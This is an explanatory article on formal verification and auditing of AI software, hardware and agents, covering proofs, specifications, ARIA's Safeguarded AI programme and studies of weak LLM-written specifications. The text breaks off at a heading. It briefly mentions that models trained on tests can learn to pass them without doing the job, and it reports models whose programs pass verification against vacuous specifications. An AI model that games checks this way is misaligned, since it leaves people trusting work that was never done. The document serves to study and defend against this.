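# Formal verification and auditing of AI software, hardware and multi-agent systems

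## What a formal guarantee says and what an audit adds

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking each step, that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. In an audit, someone other than the builder checks what a system is and what it did. Both practices are older than present-day AI. Auditors checked financial ledgers long before computers existed. Chip designers prove arithmetic circuits correct, and engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021.

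Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme she directs, that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by sending messages, running code or making payments.) In her somewhat more modest example, the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Reviewers who read code line by line fall behind even at that rate.

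### A small proof

A hypothetical insurer lets customers upload ZIP archives of documents, such as photographs and repair invoices. A language model reads the documents on rented accelerators, which are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. Three agents then assess the claim, check it for fraud and pay it. A person must approve any payment above £1,000, and a written policy sets out what the insurance covers.

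Suppose the insurer wants a guarantee about the approval rule. It first needs a specification, an exact, machine-readable statement of what the system must or must not do. In words: before every payment of more than £1,000, a person has approved that claim for that amount. It also needs a system model, a mathematical description of the thing under study, and a very small one will do. The state consists of a list of approvals and a list of payments, both empty at the start. Two kinds of step can change it:

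- In an approve step, a person adds a pair (c, m), a claim and an amount, to the approvals.
- In a pay step, an agent asks to pay m on claim c. The payment program adds (c, m) to the payments if m ≤ 1000 or if (c, m) is already among the approvals. Otherwise nothing happens.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start there are no payments, so the specification holds. Suppose it holds after n steps. If the next step is an approve step, it adds no payment, so it cannot violate the specification. If it is a pay step with m ≤ 1000, it adds a payment that the specification does not cover. If it is a pay step with m > 1000, it adds a payment only if (c, m) is already among the approvals, and only a person can have put it there. So the specification holds after n + 1 steps, and therefore after any number of steps.

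The argument assumes nothing about the agents. The rule holds even if they are confused or a customer has tricked them with a forged invoice, because the proof covers every request they could make. But the proof guarantees only what the specification states. This specification lets the payment program pay the same £4,000 twice on a single approval, and proving that the program meets it cannot reveal the problem.

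For anything larger, an engineer (or, increasingly, an AI system) writes the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks proofs mechanically. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. The trusted base also includes the compiler that turns the payment program into machine instructions, the runtime, the chip, and the assumption that the payment program is the only route to the bank. If an old script still holds a working bank password, money can leave without approval even though the theorem is still true. Ammann expects this to become the main worry because, she argues, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions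 around them, which people have to read and audit carefully.

A certificate is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies the property of interest. Suppose the insurer's archive reader works through an uploaded file in a loop, and the insurer wants to know that the loop always stops, whatever a customer uploads. The number of bytes not yet read can serve as a certificate. It starts at the length of the file, n, falls by at least one on each pass, and can never go below zero, so the loop stops after at most n passes. Finding the right quantity is easy for a small loop but may be the entire difficulty in a big program. In both cases, the check is to show that the quantity falls on every pass. The classic example in Ammann's thesis is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady fall shows that a physical system settles down. Researchers now train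 neural networks to act as Lyapunov functions where no one could write one by hand. Certificates are attractive for AI because an untrusted system can search for them while the checker stays small.

### What tests and audits establish

A test covers only the cases that somebody tried. In a ZIP archive, each file's header has two four-byte fields for the compressed and uncompressed sizes, which makes 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) possible pairs. A tester trying a million pairs a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. A proof treats the two sizes as unknowns and covers every pair at once. This matters most where an attacker picks the input, since the attacker will look for a pair that no one tested.

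Tests do have one advantage over proofs. They run on the real machine, with the real compiler and chip, so they can expose a false assumption in the trusted base that a proof takes as given.

An audit establishes facts about a particular system or its history. For example, it can check whether the program that paid a certain claim last March was the one the engineers verified, whether a person pressed the approval button or an agent did it with the person's login, and whether anyone has removed entries from the log. A theorem about approvals and payments cannot settle these questions, because they concern what actually ran and what happened. The evidence has to come from a hardware-signed statement of what software is running (an attestation), a log in which later alterations are detectable, or someone going through the records. Unlike a proof, an audit does not cover future behavior, so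 showing that every large payment last year had an approval does not establish that next year's will.

A buyer of assurance therefore usually needs both, and can easily overlook the link between them. Ammann writes that anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question and not to some other system. She points to existing work on zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly, which do not reveal its private inputs), confidential computing and software supply chain security. She thinks they all need further work before they fit problems of this size. An assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, can then draw on proofs, tests and audit findings.

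### World model, safety specification, verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a general scheme for applying such methods to AI. It has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

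The guarantee can be probabilistic. Ammann's example is a specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. Verifiers also vary in strength. A strong verifier produces a formal proof of the bound that a proof assistant can check, while a weaker one might compute the bound using a procedure that converges on the right answer at a known rate.

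The qualification "relative to the world model" matters most, because the difficulty of proving a guarantee depends almost entirely on how much the world model has to cover. The payment proof fits the scheme with a world model of two lists and two kinds of step. If the insurer instead wanted a guarantee, under the same scheme, that the system wrongly refuses fewer than one valid claim in 10,000, the world model would have to include what happened in the customer's kitchen, how invoices come to be false, and how the language model responds to a blurred photograph.

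### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, and became the first director of its *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme page gives the budget as £59m. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". The intended uses were mostly in cyber-physical control, where software controls a physical process such as an energy network.

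One strand of the programme was to develop the machine learning that this required. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered one organisation a grant of £18m, with applications due by 1 October 2025. ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model over the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He had come to think it more likely than not that the agency would choose no team, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop, he agreed.

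In the same interview, Dalrymple widened the scope of the programme's other main strand, the tools. The toolkit had aimed narrowly at assurance for cyber-physical control. It would now also serve people who verify programs and chips, people who need to audit groups of interacting agents, and people whose knowledge is not yet in formal terms. His first reason was that if AI is going to change society sooner than expected, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical industry. His second was that as AI systems carry out longer and more complicated research on their own, people will need tools to oversee it, and the AI systems should be able to extend those tools themselves.

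Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect point-to-point connections over the open internet, such as those that now replace dedicated wires in power grids and air traffic control. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the open-source tools. A model trained on tests can learn to pass them without doing the job. He argued that cheating is harder when the model has to satisfy a proof kernel, because it must prove correctness for all cases.

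In 2026 ARIA also changed the programme's applications. It dropped the planned second round of cyber-physical projects, though it let the existing ones finish, and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way of releasing AI than the general-purpose chat interface. That plan was based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, which ARIA considers events to have falsified. Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she confirms that the £18m has gone to tooling and adds a political reason for the change, which is that she judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

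The current funding call for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a fair idea of the guarantees the agency now thinks are achievable. ARIA is seeking teams to build security-critical software components for production use, with machine-checked proofs of their key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner attacks each verified system.

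None of these reasons shows that guarantees about the physical world are unattainable, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among the later targets. Her whole plan assumes that AI agents can speed up formal work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but she concedes that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

### Why code and chip designs suit proof

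Cybersecurity is also a sensible place to start because people wrote the rules that programs follow. In a programming language with a precise definition, every statement has a known effect on memory, and in a digital circuit design, the output of every logic gate is a known function of its inputs. The world model therefore takes almost no extra work to obtain. In general it is the hardest component to get, because scientists have to discover the rules that something like a river or a human cell follows, and they find them only approximately.

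Programs and circuit diagrams already have exact definitions, but a C program may contain operations whose effect the language standard leaves undefined, and a fabricated chip is a physical object rather than a diagram. Even with an exact definition, proof can take a lot of computing and effort. A chip engineer who joined the debate described below cited a verification of floating-point arithmetic in which double-precision division alone took seven and a half hours of computing, even after the engineers had broken the problem into parts. Ammann acknowledges that proof is also difficult for software. Components such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, held up under sustained attack in an American defence programme whose test vehicles included a manned helicopter, but the effort of proof has historically scaled badly with the size of the system. She is betting that AI will change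 this.

### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson made the sharpest argument against expecting too much from formal guarantees in 2024. He criticized both the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier, bolder proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who held that proof was the only dependable way to control very capable AI.

Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. In his example, the Perseverance lander, the verification tool showed that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, programming and software faults account for about 20% of the total risk of failure, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

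Dickson doubts that a formal model can include the physical world for the threats that matter most. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over years, while the leading cell simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state, and a multi-year effort at Google to map a millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes. He also does not expect AI to solve these problems in time, because it helps mainly with finding proofs, and the bottleneck is modelling and specification.

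His last objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't establish that a particular physical machine matches the one described, with no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects. He says there is no way to tell when the machine is running a chatbot that people reach over the internet.

Dickson assumes his opponents promise a failure rate of zero. That describes Tegmark and Omohundro better than Dalrymple and colleagues, who allow for bounds on probability. This difference does not help Dalrymple and colleagues much, though, because a bound is incorrect if it is computed from a wrong model.

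Omohundro's main reply was that engineers can design systems so that their safety can be proved. An engineer has to verify only the program she is building, and she can build it in a form that permits a proof. The halting problem, which critics of verification often cite, does not prevent this, because it rules out only a method that decides for every possible program whether it will ever stop. In Omohundro's similar treatment of the DNA example, the synthesis machine would refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a competent authority. The proof would then have to cover only the cryptography and the tamper-resistant hardware, and the committee that signs would judge the biology.

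Omohundro also thinks Dickson is too gloomy about physics. He argues that the basic laws governing everyday matter are known, and that each branch of engineering has its own models with known ranges of validity, which is why bridges stand for centuries. A proof assistant could check a bridge design against the engineers' rules, and anyone could then confirm the result without trusting the designer. Another participant in the debate made the good objection that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably satisfy every rule and still build one that collapses. Omohundro granted that today's practices would not withstand a powerful adversary, and took this as a reason to formalise more.

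By the end, Dickson and Omohundro were closer than their opening statements suggest. Dickson accepts that verifying code against internal faults is worthwhile and will become more so. Omohundro says he mostly wants proof for mundane things, namely software, hardware and protocols that an adversary cannot exploit. They still disagree about how far proof can reach beyond those.

Dickson's first premise is true for software but matters little, because a program consists of symbols. A proof about the insurer's archive reader covers every archive, so the lack of data about starting conditions hardly matters either. His point about identity still holds fully, and it is the main reason a software proof also needs an audit. Another participant pointed out a further limit. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's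 database server, she would need a model of that server that includes the fault.

For hardware, the strength of a formal guarantee depends on whether it covers the design or the physical device. Omohundro's case for tractable models holds for the design, but a device can behave in ways its digital model excludes. He gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until neighbouring bits flip, which is impossible in the digital model. His remedy is to model the electrical effect formally. Dickson distrusts this kind of physical modelling, although a memory chip is a far smaller thing to model than a human body. The identity problem is also at its worst with hardware, for an insurer that rents accelerators it has never seen.

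An agent's requests to tools are discrete messages in a fixed format, so a rule about them can be proved to hold, provided that every request passes through a program that enforces the rule. The payment proof above is an example of this, and it follows Omohundro's advice about designing for verification. It is harder to prove that an agent's judgements are correct. Whether a pipe burst suddenly or had leaked for months depends on the physical state of a kitchen wall, so all of Dickson's doubts about modelling apply. One of them arises even before the modelling begins. Dickson observes that misinformation is hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. An insurer that wants its agents to assess claims "fairly", or to pay for "sudden" damage as its policy promises, has the same trouble finding an exact statement to prove.

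## Writing a specification and checking that it says what was meant

A practical way to start on a specification is to list what could go wrong. For the insurer's archive reader, the list might look like this:

- A crafted archive makes the reader write outside its own memory, and the attacker takes over the machine.
- A tiny archive unpacks into files that fill the disk.
- The reader never finishes.
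- The reader drops a photograph, and the model assesses the claim without it.
- The archive contains a forged invoice.

The next step is to look for a property that rules out each harm and can be stated exactly. The first three are easy: every write stays inside the reader's memory, the unpacked files total at most 500 MB, and the reader always stops. The dropped photograph is harder, but the ZIP format has a published definition, so the insurer can require every file in an accepted archive to come out with the content the format assigns to it. No statement about bytes separates a forged invoice from a genuine one, so that harm belongs on a second list, for tests and fraud checks. The insurer should keep that list next to the proof so that nobody assumes the proof covers forgery.

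A reader that refuses every archive would avoid the first four harms but be useless. A program that does nothing satisfies any property that only forbids behavior, so a specification must also require useful work. Here, it must state which archives the reader has to accept.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A precondition states what must be true of the input when a program starts. A postcondition states what must be true when it finishes, usually as a relation between output and input. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, a program f meets the specification if

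for every input x: if P(x) holds, then f finishes and Q(x, f(x)) holds.

A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that a useless or wrong system also satisfies it. In the extreme cases, no input satisfies the precondition P or every output satisfies the postcondition Q, so every program that finishes meets the specification. In general, a more demanding precondition or a less demanding postcondition makes the proof easier and the guarantee weaker.

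The archive reader's precondition should allow any sequence of bytes. If it required a valid ZIP archive, the proof would guarantee nothing about malformed files, which are what an attacker sends. Programs that change stored data also need a frame condition, a list of what they may alter. Without one, the reader could unpack an archive correctly, delete another customer's photographs, and still meet its specification.

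### A sorting specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose the insurer wants to sort the invoice amounts on a claim. The input x is any list of whole numbers and the output is a list r. An obvious postcondition is that the output is in order:

(1) for all positions i < j in r, r[i] ≤ r[j].

A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification. The empty list has no positions, so no pair of positions can violate the condition, and a proof assistant would rightly accept a proof that the program is correct under this specification.

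The missing requirement is that r is a permutation of x, meaning that it holds the same numbers, each the same number of times:

(2) for every number v, v occurs in r exactly as often as in x.

If x = (3, 1, 2), the number 3 occurs once in x and never in the empty list, so condition (2) fails for v = 3. The same argument works for any input with at least one element, so the empty-list program no longer meets the specification. Condition (2) has to compare counts, because if it required only the same length and the same set of values, a program could turn (1, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 2) and still meet the specification.

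Together, (1) and (2) allow only one output for each x. It lists the smallest number in x as many times as it occurs there, then the next smallest, and so on. Few specifications are this strict. If the insurer sorts whole invoices by date, two invoices from the same day may come out in either order, and only the insurer knows whether their order matters.

*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its stress-testing of specifications with seven wrong sorting programs. The table shows which of these programs would meet each of three versions of the postcondition on every input.

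| What the wrong program returns | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered, same counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty list | meets it | fails | fails |
| Only the first number | meets it | fails | fails |
| The first number, repeated to full length | meets it | meets it | fails |
| Zeros, to full length | meets it | meets it | fails |
| 0, 1, 2, … to full length | meets it | meets it | fails |
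| The input reversed | fails | fails | fails |
| The input unchanged | fails | fails | fails |

### Trying the specification on known answers

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the person who wants the program can finally judge whether a specification is right. Every automatic check is therefore a proxy for that person's judgment. The simplest check needs no program, only a set of inputs with their correct outputs. The specification is sound on this set if it accepts every correct pair. To measure completeness, the tester alters each output and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

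When the specification requires only that the output be in order, the check accepts the correct answer (1, 2, 3) for the input (3, 1, 2) and rejects the altered answer (3, 2, 1). The specification looks fine until the tester thinks of trying the empty list as an answer, which the check wrongly accepts because an empty list counts as ordered.

This happens to experts as well. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks specifications written alongside the code. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require shared elements to appear in the result. Lahiri reports that automated checks caught this flaw and, across the whole evaluation,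 found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labellers had missed.

The check misses errors on inputs nobody listed, and it depends heavily on how the tester makes the wrong outputs. To measure how much, Bai and colleagues started from Verina, a benchmark of programming tasks in the proof assistant Lean, which has on average about 6 correct pairs and 13 wrong outputs per task. They collected specifications from six language models, then had another model write programs that satisfied those specifications but gave different answers from the benchmark's reference program. They used the outputs of these programs as new tests, for an average of 370 correct pairs and 1,114 wrong outputs per task.

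Of the specifications GPT-5.5 wrote, 68.8% passed the original tests but only 44.4% passed the enlarged set, so about a third of those that passed the original tests were faulty. The pass rate for its program code fell less, from 96.8% to 86.2%. Expanding the tests cost $58.89 in model fees, making this one of the cheaper ways to find out that a specification is wrong. This method needs a correct reference program, which a new project usually lacks. It also needs tasks with one right answer per input, since otherwise an output that differs from the reference may still be correct.

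### Breaking the program on purpose

An engineer can test a specification by damaging a program that verifies and running the verifier again. If the damaged program still verifies, the specification may be too weak to rule out the damage. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates this for Dafny with 40 kinds of small change, such as deleting a statement or replacing < with ≤. Its opening example is a function that finds common elements. Deleting the block that adds elements to the result makes the function always return an empty list, but it still verifies.

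They tried the tool on 794 programs, which gave 118,458 pairs of original and damaged programs, and inspected 284 of the surviving damaged programs by hand. They found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. The inspection takes the most work, because a damaged program may survive only because it behaves exactly like the original. A rejection can also mislead, because a change inside a loop can stop the verifier from proving that the loop ends. The verifier then rejects the program whether or not the postcondition would have caught the fault.

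The technique also gives some evidence about the verifier. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes making 32 faulty versions of a program called SimpleMultiSig and confirming that the prover could not verify any of them. The author had worried about bugs in the prover as much as in the specification. An earlier tool, IronSpec, strengthens the specification instead of changing the program. If the program still verifies, it does more than the original specification required. Amaral and colleagues report that this exposed two faults in 14 Dafny methods.

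### Asking a second author and the client

Two people can independently write specifications from the same requirement. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, then looks for an input and output that one specification allows and the other forbids. The client can decide whether each case it finds should be allowed. The comparison misses any misreading that both authors share. A shared misreading is likely when the requirement is ambiguous, and more likely still when separate runs of the same language model wrote the two specifications.

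If one of the two specifications is a trusted reference, the new postcondition must imply the reference postcondition, so that it guarantees at least as much. The implication between preconditions must go the other way, from the reference to the new specification, because otherwise the new specification excludes inputs that the program is supposed to handle.

The client can also judge examples. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3) should give (2, 2). If the user answers no, the result should contain no duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small, used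 benchmark problems, and measured judgements of code rather than of full specifications. If all the candidates make the same mistake, TiCoder asks no question about it.

For the insurer's approval rule, the useful example to show is the run that pays £4,000 twice on a single approval. If the insurer objects, the rule can be corrected to require that, for every claim c and every amount m above £1,000, the pair (c, m) never occurs more often among the payments than among the approvals. The earlier payment program violates the corrected rule after one approval and two requests, so it must be changed to compare the two counts before it pays. The insurer should also see a run with four payments of £1,000 on the same claim and no approval, which both versions of the rule allow. Whether this run is wrong depends on what the insurer meant by a payment above £1,000, which a solver cannot determine.

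Clients who cannot read logic may prefer back-translation, in which someone who has not seen the original requirement restates the formal specification in plain words, and the client compares the result with that requirement. The risk is that the translator corrects a mistake in the specification while translating it. A hurried translator would render GPT-4's faulty specification as "returns the elements that both arrays contain", which is what everybody had meant. It probably helps to ask the translator for odd behaviour that the specification permits, such as an empty result when the arrays do share elements. There is little evidence on any of this, and Lahiri counts plain-language explanation of formal properties as part of a largely unexplored design problem.

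### How often verified programs rest on bad specifications

Studies define a bad specification differently, so there is no single figure for how common they are. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found the largest gap between passing verification and having a meaningful specification. They reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. For most of them, verification showed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish.

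The other 98.1% were not necessarily vacuous, as the paper warns. A good postcondition, such as "the result is twice the input", fails the test if it is written directly into the program, while an empty condition passes if it has a name. The original system's example prompt also had no postcondition, so the model may have followed the example.

Their own system rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the separate specification, but the specification itself may still not express what was meant. In one of their illustrations, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for (5, 3, 7) passes. On two sets of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could faulty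 translation from Dafny to Rust or mistakes in the tests.

Hidden tests also catch only wrong programs, so a correct program with a worthless specification passes them even though its certificate proves almost nothing. On the second set, 1,316 programs both verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) passed a stricter check that also examined the precondition and postcondition.

The same limit applies to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* by Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026). They wrote and verified 60 Dafny programs for programming-contest problems by hand (the NL2VC-60 collection) and tested seven open-weight models on 11 of the problems. The best model, Gemma 4-31B, produced a verified program for 10 of the 11 when it could retry after error messages. To catch programs that verified only because their specifications were weak, they ran the verified programs on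 community-written test cases from the site uDebug. They report "several instances", including programs that simply returned a constant, but give no count. Eleven problems would in any case be too few to estimate a rate reliably.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how often verified programs rest on incomplete specifications. Its 400 tasks, in C, Java, Rust and Python, each have a hand-written list of conditions that a faithful specification must cover. Four language models wrote their own specifications and then programs to meet them. Averaged over models and languages, 71.0% of the programs verified, but only about 44% verified against a specification that covered the whole requirement. Nearly four in ten verified programs therefore rested on an incomplete specification. Results were much worse in C, where 225 of 400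 attempts verified and only 67 of those had full coverage. Some of the shortfall may come from the procedure for matching specifications to the listed conditions, which gives no credit for clauses it cannot interpret.

Better proof tools do not fix inadequate specifications. When DeepSeek V3.2 was allowed to repair its C programs using the verifier's error messages, the number that passed verification rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also had an adequate specification rose only from 8 to 11.

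People who inspected specifications by hand found lower rates of flaws. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that, in a small random sample of successes from each language, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The specifications came from existing sources instead of the models under test.

A specification can also be wrong because its author looked at the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program that might or might not satisfy it. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 did not. Those programs should fail verification against a faithful specification, but the models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak to expose the bug or that described the program's wrong behaviour as intended. A workflow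 that started from the requirement alone and introduced the code only afterwards did not fully solve this problem. An alternative method that reasons about the code in ordinary language, without formal proof, was better at predicting whether the program satisfied the requirement.

### Whether proof only moves the error

These results support the old objection that verification merely moves errors from the code to the specification. Amaral and colleagues cite a study that found 16 faults in three carefully built, formally verified distributed systems. Some of these faults came from incorrect or incomplete specifications.

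The usual reply is that a specification is shorter than the code and easier to review. This is plainly right for sorting. The same two-line specification covers every sorting program, however intricate, so it doesn't change when an engineer replaces the program with a faster one. The reply holds even though verified programs can contain more annotation than code, because much of that annotation consists of loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop, and the verifier checks those. A wrong invariant makes the proof fail, so it cannot make a false guarantee pass. The reviewer has to read only the preconditions, the postconditions and the definitions they use.

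A specification's independence from the code matters at least as much as its length. If one person writes the specification and another writes the code, a bug passes verification only if the specification happens to permit it. This protection largely disappears when one language model writes both from the same misreading, or derives the specification from the code.

The reply also fails when the specification is long or its readers are not fluent in the notation. The SimpleMultiSig study calls a bug in the specification "very possible" for both reasons. The reviewers of GPT-4's faulty specification approved it even though it was only two lines long. A short specification can also take a lot of work to write. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) states that writing a precise specification often takes more effort than verifying the code. Erfan and colleagues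 spent about 350 person-hours on the specifications, code and proofs for their 60 programs, or nearly six hours per program.

The insurer's archive reader has requirements of both kinds. The memory and size limits take a few lines to state and would be the same for any archive reader, so proving them is a clear gain. The requirement that every file comes out intact has to include the rules of the ZIP format, so it may end up about as long as a simple unpacking program. One way to avoid writing both is to generate the program from the specification. In 3DGen, which Lahiri describes, language models translate the prose of a network standard into 3D, a small language for describing data formats, and a verified compiler turns the description into a parser. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Reviewers then have one description to compare with the standard, but any mistake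 in that description carries over into the parser.

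## Proving that software meets its specification

Once the insurer has a specification for its archive reader, it needs a proof that the code meets that specification. An engineer can annotate the program and use a tool to turn the annotations into formulas for an SMT solver, or write the proof step by step in a proof assistant. AI systems now attempt both methods, with very uneven success.

### Turning a loop into conditions for a solver

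Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both rely on a solver. Suppose the archive reader adds up the file sizes declared in an archive's n headers so it can compare the total with the 500 MB limit. If the sizes are s[0], …, s[n−1] and sum(s, k) is the sum of the first k of them, then sum(s, 0) = 0 and sum(s, k + 1) = sum(s, k) + s[k]. The postcondition is total = sum(s, n).

```
total := 0;  i := 0
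while i < n
    invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n
    invariant total = sum(s, i)
{
    total := total + s[i]
    i := i + 1
}
```

The loop invariant, which has two parts here, is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. With sizes 40, 10 and 25, the pair (i, total) runs through (0, 0), (1, 40), (2, 50) and (3, 75), and the invariant holds at each point. No tool can run the loop for every possible archive, so Dafny uses the invariant to replace the loop with a few formulas that contain no loop. These are the verification conditions:

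- Start: 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and 0 = sum(s, 0).
- Each pass: if 0 ≤ i < n and total = sum(s, i), then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and total + s[i] = sum(s, i + 1).
- End: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n, total = sum(s, i) and i ≥ n, then total = sum(s, n).
- Memory: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then s has an element at position i.
- Termination: n − i falls on every pass and never drops below zero.

For each condition, the solver searches for values that would make it false. The "each pass" condition would be false only if total + s[i] differed from sum(s, i + 1). But sum(s, i + 1) is defined as sum(s, i) + s[i], which equals total + s[i], so no such values exist and the condition holds for every archive. When the solver finds values, they point to a possible bug. When it runs out of time, the tool reports a failure, and the engineer doesn't know whether the program is wrong or the proof is merely incomplete.

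Someone has to supply the invariant, and this is usually the hard part. The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, for example, is true but too weak on its own. When Dafny checks the code after the loop, it can assume only two things about the loop: that the invariant holds and that the loop has ended. It would therefore have no information about the total and would reject a correct program.

The example also hides an assumption about numbers. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, but a running program usually stores a number in a fixed number of bits. If the total has 32 bits, two files that each declare 2^31 bytes add up to 2^32, which the machine stores as zero. An archive that claims more than 4 GB then passes the 500 MB check. Verus works with Rust's fixed-width integers and adds the condition total + s[i] < 2^32, which fails here. The programmer can fix the loop by stopping before any addition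 that would exceed 500 MB. (The declared sizes are only claims, so the reader must also count the bytes it really unpacks.)

### Writing the proof in a proof assistant

A proof assistant such as Lean shows the engineer the statement she still has to prove and the facts she can use. She enters a command called a tactic, which might split the problem into cases or apply a known theorem. Lean shows what remains to be proved, and she repeats the process until nothing is left. The kernel then checks the finished proof.

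For example, a toy compressor turns a list into pairs of a value and a count, so (7, 7, 7, 2) becomes (7, 3), (2, 1). To compress a value v followed by a list r, it first compresses r and then calls add(v, p) on the resulting pairs p. If the first pair in p has the value v, add raises its count by one. Otherwise, add puts (v, 1) in front. The theorem to prove is that decompress(compress(x)) = x for every list x.

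The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The empty list is immediate. For a longer list, v followed by r, the engineer needs a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove the main one) that decompress(add(v, p)) is v followed by decompress(p). The lemma holds because add either raises a count by one or creates a new pair with a single v, and both put one more v at the front of the decompressed list. Decompressing the compressed list therefore gives v followed by decompress(compress(r)), which is v followed by r by the induction hypothesis. Lean can do most of this by itself once somebody has thought of the lemma.

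### Choosing between a solver and a proof assistant

A solver saves a great deal of work when the property concerns arithmetic, array bounds or other local facts. It helps less when correctness depends on a whole data structure. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a red-black tree, a search tree that uses coloured nodes to stay balanced. It is fairly easy to prove that one rotation of a few nodes keeps them in order, but hard to prove that a complete insertion keeps the entire tree balanced. Engineers often need the finer control of a proof assistant for such proofs.

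The tools also differ in how much code must be trusted. A Dafny result relies on the solver, a very large program with a history of bugs, while a Lean result relies on a kernel of only a few thousand lines. The product's language matters too, since a team that ships Rust may prefer Verus to rewriting everything in Lean.

Leonardo de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that AI needs a proof assistant because a solver's pass-or-fail result gives it nothing to learn from. He created both Lean and Z3, a leading SMT solver, so he knows solvers' weaknesses well but also has a stake in Lean. Benchmark results so far suggest otherwise. Models do best in Dafny, where the stronger ones improve a lot when they can use the verifier's error messages.

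The choice may matter less in future. Lean now has an automatic tactic, grind, which uses techniques from SMT solvers but produces a proof that the kernel checks. It also has Velvet, a verifier in the style of Dafny. A June 2026 presentation on Lean's website reports preliminary results in which Velvet ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

### What seL4 cost

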